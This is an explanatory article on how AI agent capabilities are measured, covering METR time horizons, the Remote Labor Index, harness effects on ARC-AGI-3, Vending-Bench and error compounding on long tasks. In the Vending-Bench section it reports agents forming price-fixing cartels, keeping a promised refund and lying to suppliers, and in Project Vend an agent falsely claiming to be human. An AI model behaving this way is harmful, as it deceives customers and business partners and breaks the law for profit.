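In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that the best models could do nearly all of the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

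On 20 November, METR published longer tasks and new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The figure of "about a week" is second-hand, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

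Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Paying several specialists to spend days on a task is expensive, and some of them will fail. The tasks METR added in November take people far longer still, and their human times are also estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The longest horizons therefore depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

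The choice of tasks affects the estimate too. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how it counted cheating.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This is because if every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, so the ratios between models stay the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. For example, if METR gave its harder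 tasks to its stronger contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

The November update also included work that is hard to check automatically, and people did better than models on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on software tasks evidently doesn't mean that a model can match people on an afternoon's work that depends on judgement.

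### Are longer tasks harder for agents?

The formula only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index, whose professionals had recorded how long each project took them. For the models tested, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The center therefore decided not to report time horizons for the suite and kept the automation rate as its main score.

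Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game is quick for a skilled person, but agents can't do it acceptably. Some digital art and programming tasks take a person hours, and agents finish them in minutes. The time a person takes includes a lot of typing, drawing and looking things up, which an agent does quickly. It doesn't reflect how much a job depends on hearing, timing or spatial sense, which people use without effort.

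Two features of the data weaken the finding. The best agent passed only about 38 of the 240 projects, so there are few successes in each range of human times, and a moderate link between human time and agent success would be hard to detect. Mixing different kinds of work can also hide a pattern that exists within each kind. Suppose agents always fail at music jobs, which take people two hours, but pass 30% of web applications that take people ten hours and 20% of those that take twenty. The overall figures would suggest that ten-hour jobs are easier than two-hour ones, even though longer web applications are harder than shorter ones.

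The pattern METR assumes appears in narrower fields. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. But the type of work made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

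Even for software, difficulty doesn't rise with human time as regularly as the formula implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons as models crossed that range may have reflected the similar difficulty of these tasks more than a large improvement in ability. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside the horizons to show where the assumption holds.

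Horizons also differ between fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a version of its method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It is therefore misleading to refer to "the time horizon of AI" without specifying the kind of work.

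Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. TechRadar's figures roughly support his estimate for OpenAI. If the two groups of tasks typically take three hours and six hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes.

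However, the two kinds of horizon measure human time differently. METR times people new to the project, whereas the researchers at these companies know their own code. If familiarity makes people ten times as fast, the upper end of the estimate Naam cites, it would explain most of the discrepancy, leaving a factor of three or four. The rest could come from unclear requests and work that is hard to specify, which METR also finds difficult for agents. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured directly. He is right that employers shouldn't take an eight-hour horizon to mean that an agent can replace a day of their staff's work, and METR gives the same warning.

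### How much time each side gets

People and agents use time so differently that the time limit can determine which of them scores higher. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested both on *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run as fast as possible. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared the results with those of AI agents of the time. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

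Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the human experts, so they led early, but the experts made better use of additional time. For both sides, the 32 hours were a total spread over several attempts, and the best one counted. The agents came from 2024, so the results don't show how much time experts would need to overtake current agents. They do show that the same experts can lose to or beat the same agents on the same tasks, depending on how much time both are given.

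Money is a more natural limit than time for agents, since their speed depends on the provider's hardware. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. The Center for AI Safety raised the cap because Fable 5's tokens cost more and a lower limit would have cut off too many projects. The higher cap is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but less suitable for deciding which model is better value for money.

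### Retries and settings

A person normally attempts a test task once, while testers can run an agent as often as they like. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. Counting the best of several attempts is fair when the agent can measure its own success, for instance by timing a program. If it can't, someone has to find the best attempt, and the cost of using the agent should include that person's time.

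Developers' comparisons can also involve different test conditions that the headline figure doesn't show. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives an example from November 2026. OpenAI advertised that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points in partial credit on Agents' Last Exam. Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model replaced Fable. Those nine tasks are 7% of the suite, enough to move Fable's score by a few points in either direction.

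### The harness on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a harness changing a result. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the suite's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which condenses the model's history into a summary. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

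ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on a partly private set of games, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

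| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels. This comparison is demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level.

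ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a truly general system should be able to handle it. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is stronger for comparisons with people. A human player remembers what she was just thinking, and erasing her plans after every move would make the test unfair. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

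Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

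## Earning money as a measure of ability

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), the AI would have to come up with an original product, plan an online business around it, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. Suleyman called this the "modern Turing test". In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if people take it for a human in conversation, which a chatbot can do by imitation. Suleyman instead wanted to test whether an AI could set goals, make plans and carry out complicated tasks.

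Money appeals to test designers partly because a total in dollars gives more weight to better-paid work, so an agent gains little from doing a few trivial jobs. People who have never heard of a benchmark also understand what it means to earn $1,000. And a business has no maximum profit, so a test of running one doesn't saturate the way a set of questions does.

Profit depends on luck as well as ability. Suppose an agent with no business sense bets the $100,000 at fair odds on a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million, Suleyman's target. If 20 such agents try, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Suleyman's test requires a product rather than a bet, but launching a product is also partly a gamble, and the agent whose product caught on would get all the publicity. Success in a large share of attempts would be much better evidence of ability than a single success. Failure would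 be only weak evidence that an agent lacks ability, because few human entrepreneurs could multiply their money tenfold either.

Suleyman predicted in 2023 that AI would create and sell products on its own within two years (The Decoder, *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*). In January 2026, when he was running Microsoft's AI division, he still described the test as a milestone to watch for. He also specified that the agent must make the money legally, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

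Researchers have since used money in more practical tests. Some add up what clients once paid for the tasks an agent completes. Others have the agent run a simulated business or a real shop.

### Pricing work that clients once paid for

In February 2025, researchers at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a suite of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Clients had paid $1 million for these jobs, which ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. A model "earned" the price of each job it got right. The best models at the time failed most of the jobs. The suite covered only software, where AI was already relatively strong.

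In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index extended the idea to many other kinds of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that involve physical labour, take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking), or produce work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). This left 43. Leaving out back-end work probably lowers the agents' scores, since programming is one of their strengths.

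The team advertised a job in each remaining category and paid the freelancers it hired an average of $41 per project for samples of their past work. The 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and they supplied 550 projects. Reviewers then rejected projects that required conversation with the client, lacked materials or used file formats that the judges couldn't open. The final suite has 240 projects in 23 categories, including some work that the team found online and got permission to use.

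The professionals reported charging $143,991 in total for these projects. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raises the means to 28.9 hours and roughly $600. The average rate works out to about $21 an hour, so the suite represents the ordinary freelance market rather than expensive agencies.

Three people judge each deliverable, spending up to 20 minutes on it, and the majority decides. People still do the judging because an AI judge passed far too much of the newest models' work. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because agents fail almost everything. Two judges who each approved 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team's recheck of every deliverable the judges had passed is a better safeguard.

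Alongside the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues report an Elo score, a type of rating borrowed from chess. Judges compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the one closer to completing it, or the better one if both have completed it. Human professionals are set at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. In the first round, an agent called Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so Manus would win about 64% of their comparisons. The scores distinguish between agents that fail nearly every project, but they don't show that either agent is useful to a client.

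The dollars earned are the sum of the original prices of the projects an agent completes. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of getting all 240 projects done:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is what the professional charged, and cost(AI) is what the cheapest successful agent cost to run. If no agent succeeds, cost(AI) is infinite and the formula uses the professional's price.

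Suppose three projects originally cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent costs $20 per project to run but completes only the $200 one. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. This assumes the client knows in advance which project to give the agent. A client who doesn't know would try the agent on all three for $60, then pay professionals $800 for the two failures. The total would be $860, a saving of 14%, and someone would also have to check three sets of files.

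### What went wrong in the failed projects

Mazeika and colleagues analysed about 400 of the judges' explanations from the first round. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and a deliverable could have more than one problem. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, or produced several views of a house whose appearance changed between them.

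A freelancer would notice many of these errors on opening the finished file. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check and fix their work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, advertisements and logos, written reports, and code for interactive charts. An agent could do most of these by producing text, code, a single image or a sound file.

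By mid-2026, the examples the Center for AI Safety published had subtler faults. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded in a way a jeweller would reject. In another, newer models made an animated advertisement for a tree-care company that was smoother and better matched to the supplied voiceover, but still not good enough for a client to accept. These are selected examples, and the center has not published an updated count of failure types, so they don't show how common corrupted or incomplete files still are.

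### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus had the highest automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75% and Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be chance. The agents in the first round were at most four projects apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

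Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score covers only the 218 projects the testers had evaluated before the model was suspended. The US government restricted access to it on 12 June over its cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22 projects, so the interruption made little difference.

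Fable 5 is still first on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the top score of 15.8% may well understate what the best agents can do now. But newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, half as much as the older Manus.

The sixfold rise since October 2025 reflects changes to the tests as well as better models. In the first round, the budget was $30 per project, and most models ran in either the open-source harness OpenHands or one that Scale AI had built. By mid-2026 the testers had moved to Claude Code and Codex CLI and allowed up to 24 hours and at least $50 per project, with a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. They had also added a second agent to criticise drafts, which addresses the agents' failure to check their own work, one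 of the main weaknesses in the first round. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved results but didn't publish by how much.

The harness affected results even in the first round, when GPT-5 completed four projects using a command line and two operating the computer through the screen. Rerunning an older model such as Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would show how much of the later improvement came from the set-up. Without that test, the growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly the models themselves are improving.

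The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more informative, because both ran in Claude Code with a critic and the same time limit. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, so it could not necessarily do three times as much work. Most of the increase from 8.3% to 15.8% therefore probably came from the model rather than the larger budget.

### Counting projects or dollars

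Suppose an agent completes nine projects worth $200 each but fails one worth $5,000. It has completed 90% of the projects and earned 26% of the money ($1,800 of $6,800). Another agent that completes only the $5,000 project has a success rate of 10% but earns 74% of the money. A client with a small job should prefer the first agent. The dollar figures would be more useful to an economist estimating how much freelance spending agents could replace.

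The first results on the Remote Labor Index show the same effect on a smaller scale. The project counts here are calculated from the automation rates.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
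| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the available money was less than half its share of projects completed. The projects Manus completed were worth $287 on average, more than the median price but less than half the mean, so agents earned almost none of the money in the large commissions. Ranking agents by earnings also changes their order, since GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more.

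Weighting projects by price makes a small suite less reliable, because a few expensive projects dominate the total. On the Remote Labor Index, a single $10,000 project would account for 0.4% of the projects but 7% of the money. An agent that completed only that project would earn almost six times as much as Manus did by completing six, so one mistaken judgement about whether the project was completed could create or erase the lead.

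Price is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It depends partly on where a freelancer lives, how busy she is and how well she negotiates. If one designer charges $200 for a logo and another charges $1,000 for a similar one, an agent that produces both will earn five times as much from the second without showing more ability. The automation rate avoids this problem but gives a short audio edit and a 100-hour architecture project equal weight. Publishing both figures, as Mazeika and colleagues did, is better than choosing one. The announcement of Fable 5's results gives only the automation rate.

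### Running a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous AI agents, built Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can find customers, negotiate and manage its money over time, which adding up old prices doesn't test. In the first version, from 2025, an agent ran a simulated vending machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,218, while the one person who tried it finished with about $844. A single person's result is a very weak human baseline, since someone else might have done far better or gone bankrupt.

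In the current version, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers charge unreasonable prices or try to substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

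Every agent faces the same market, which makes the comparison fairer than one between real businesses in different places. Averaging five runs also reduces the effect of luck. However, there is no maximum score, so it is harder to tell whether a balance is good. Andon Labs has estimated from the simulation's rules that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, but nobody has shown that a typical person could achieve this.

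In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, and Futurism reported that it had beaten GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 16-fold gain was larger than the tenfold gain in Suleyman's test, though far below Andon Labs' estimate. But $500 is much easier to multiply than the $100,000 in Suleyman's test, and formulas simulated the agent's customers. The agent didn't have to invent a product or persuade anyone to want it.

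Andon Labs also runs a version with several competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine on the same busy street in San Francisco and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. This figure isn't comparable with Opus 4.6's $8,000, because competitors can take an agent's customers or agree with it to keep prices high.

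The agents tried to agree on prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon began selling below it. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page of news about the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. Such agreements between competing companies are illegal in many countries. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and that, to get better prices, it had falsely told suppliers it bought only from them.

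The instructions partly explain this behaviour, since they emphasise making as much profit as possible. But a shop owner who tells a manager to maximise profit still expects her to pay refunds and obey the law. Suleyman later required the AI to make its money legally, which fits that expectation, though someone would have to check the agent's emails and accounts to enforce it.

Ranking agents by bank balance alone can put the wrong one first. Suppose one agent finishes with $8,000 but owes customers $500 in refunds, while another pays every refund and finishes with $7,600. The first ranks higher even though it would have only $7,500 after paying its debts. Because the simulation stops after a year, the first agent also avoids the later losses from customers who no longer trust it. Testers could deduct unpaid debts and money made by deception, or publish the number of dishonest acts beside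 the balance.

Running a business and completing freelance projects also seem to require somewhat different abilities. Distill Intelligence reports that Fable 5 has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index but underperformed on Vending-Bench. This is weak evidence because the report is second-hand and gives no figures, but the difference would not be surprising, since an excellent designer can be bad at running a studio.

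### Running a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested an agent with real customers and real money. In Project Vend, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. The shop lost money during the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The first phase took place about two years after Suleyman's prediction and suggests that he was too optimistic about how soon agents could run a business unaided.

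For the second phase, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the agent's instructions to address what had gone wrong. Changing both was a sensible way to improve the shop, but it makes the two phases a weak comparison between models, because the new instructions might have helped Sonnet 3.7 as well.

Another shop, a large vending kiosk in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, did even worse. Two agents took it over with $1,000 to start, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive. Futurism reported that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business ran out of money.

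The customers in these experiments were employees of an AI company and journalists, who had good reason to test what they could talk the agent into. Most shops have fewer customers like that, so the same agents would probably have lost less money elsewhere. The experiments still exposed a real weakness, because an agent that gives discounts to anyone with a good story can't safely control a company's money. A simulation reveals this problem only if its designers think to include such customers.

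Real shops are also hard to use for ranking models. Testers can't repeat the same month with another model and the same customers, and a shop may do well because of its location or a popular product. Sales figures can also mislead. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, an agent Andon Labs has tested in retail management, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on an event in return for publicity. An agent can have high sales while selling goods at a loss, so the useful figure is what remains after paying for stock, rent, wages and running the model.

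### Why a past price is not income

On the Remote Labor Index, an agent "earns" what a client once paid a professional for the same project. To make a profit in practice, it would have to win the commission, answer the client's questions, make revisions and cover its costs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each of the 240 projects, or $36,000 in total, although half of the projects had originally cost $200 or less. If its 38 successes were worth as much on average as Manus's, they would bring in about $10,900. Its actual spending was probably well below the limit, which the Center for AI Safety set high enough for most projects to finish. Without the real figures, it isn't clear whether Fable 5 would have made a profit.

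The price would also change once agents could do the work. If a designer used to charge $200 for a logo and clients can now get an equally good one from an agent for $5, a seller who uses the same agent can no longer charge $200. The dollars-earned figure still counts the logo as $200, while autoflation counts the client's $195 saving. Dollars earned therefore measure the old cost of the work an agent can replace, not the income its owner could expect.

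Most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust the prices for inflation, so they conclude that the prices probably understate what the work is worth today. For work that AI does well, the prices may instead overstate it. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the projects on the Remote Labor Index fall into that range. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market overall. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter, but the average revenue from each fell by 13%.

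SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while hourly rates became more useful. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. An agent entering this market would compete mainly on price, so the fees that professionals charged several years ago poorly predict what it would earn.

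OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related freelance projects. Prices for routine work could still be falling, since clients may be paying less for simple tasks while commissioning more ambitious ones.

Scoring each project as a complete success or failure can also understate an agent's economic value. A client who gets a nearly usable floor plan from an agent and pays an architect $50 to correct it may save most of the original price, but on the Remote Labor Index the agent earns nothing for that project. In a survey reported by PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said they had been asked to fix or finish work that AI had produced, and 28.7% said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

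## Where agents fail on long, multi-step jobs

An agent can be very reliable at individual steps and still fail most long jobs, because a long job gives it many opportunities to make a mistake that ruins the result. For example, one wrong dimension can make a floor plan useless, even if everything else on it is right.

### How small errors add up

The simplest model of a long job assumes that every step has to succeed, errors are independent, and the agent can't repair them. If each step succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 10-step job 90% of the time, a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. Its chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, compared with 693 steps at 99.9% per step. An improvement that is barely noticeable on short tasks can therefore make jobs ten times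 as long feasible.

Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the model underestimates how often they succeed. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective failure rate of 0.1%, and it completes a 100-step job 90% of the time. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of this kind. Its 11 professional projects are split into 150 parts, in which agents build on their own earlier work. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 failed to hand in a workbook of transactions and scored zero on that part. During the next part, it noticed the omission and rebuilt the 3,327-row workbook. It finished with 84.1 out of 100, the highest score on the project.

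Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes about 100 errors over 100 jobs of 100 steps each. If these errors fall at random, about 37 jobs contain none, but if they all fall in the same ten jobs, the other 90 are perfect. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, gives evidence of clustering. Claude Fable 5.1 had four attempts at each task and succeeded in 17.8% of them. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 54% of them at least once. It solved only 24.6% at least once, but succeeded in about 72% of its attempts at those. Fable 5.1 was fairly dependable on a minority of tasks and failed all four attempts at the rest, which is very different from having a small chance of failure at every step.

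### Whether length itself makes work harder

The model can also be too optimistic, because a step may be harder in the middle of a long job than on its own. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, argues that falling success rates on longer tasks don't prove this. Longer tasks have more steps where ordinary errors can occur, and those steps may be harder even on their own.

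Peng and colleagues propose testing the same agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work, and multiplying the results to predict its success on the whole job. If an agent makes each of four repairs to a program 80% of the time, it should make all four about 41% of the time. If it actually does so 10% of the time, compounding doesn't explain the whole failure. They call the difference the horizon residual:

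Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Here Γ is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41, because the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps by repairing mistakes. The residual doesn't show what caused the difference, so Peng and colleagues suggest changing one thing at a time, for example by clearing or condensing the agent's record of past work, and checking whether the shortfall shrinks.

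They also distinguish the amount of work in a job from how much each stage depends on earlier ones. Renaming 100 unrelated files is a lot of work, but a mistake in one leaves the other 99 intact. Changing the structure of a database may take only four stages, but an error in the first can ruin the storage code, the programming interface and the application built on top of it.

ChainSWE, a set of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains, provides direct evidence that agents' own past work gets in their way. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, since agents often succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, but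 chance would not lower the average by 22 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues also cite SWE-Milestone, on which agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted software milestones separately and at most 38% when they worked through them continuously. This is weaker evidence because failures compound even if the agent gets no worse as it goes. If a milestone requires three earlier ones and the agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will complete all four only 41% of the time.

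### OSWorld 2.0

The tasks in the original OSWorld take people about two minutes, while nearly 70% of the 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* take a skilled user more than an hour. In one task, the agent files a travel expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It has to read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges and get the employee's details from an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

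A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned about each field from tutorials, manuals, online discussions and the software itself, and drew on their own experience. This is less direct than collecting professionals' past projects, as the Berkeley team did for Agents' Last Exam, so some tasks may not reflect what matters in a profession. The group also tried interviews, which worked well but cost too much to use widely. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, and language models tended to generate strings of unrelated operations.

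The annotators built working copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that every agent faces the same conditions. For tasks with missing or contradictory information, a simulated user answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. Two other annotators then did each task from start to finish to check that it was possible and that the scoring was fair.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent earns a partial score for the checkpoints it meets, but full completion requires all of them. The table shows results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The top three models could take several actions per step, while the others could take only one.

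| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed noticeably fewer tasks. Partial scores are useful for comparing weak agents because most of their attempts would otherwise score zero. Counting only fully completed tasks is closer to what a user needs, though it can be harsh. An expense claim with one wrong amount may earn more than 95% of the marks, but the company will still send it back.

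GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5, excluding the cost of paying a person to check which tasks are finished.

Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

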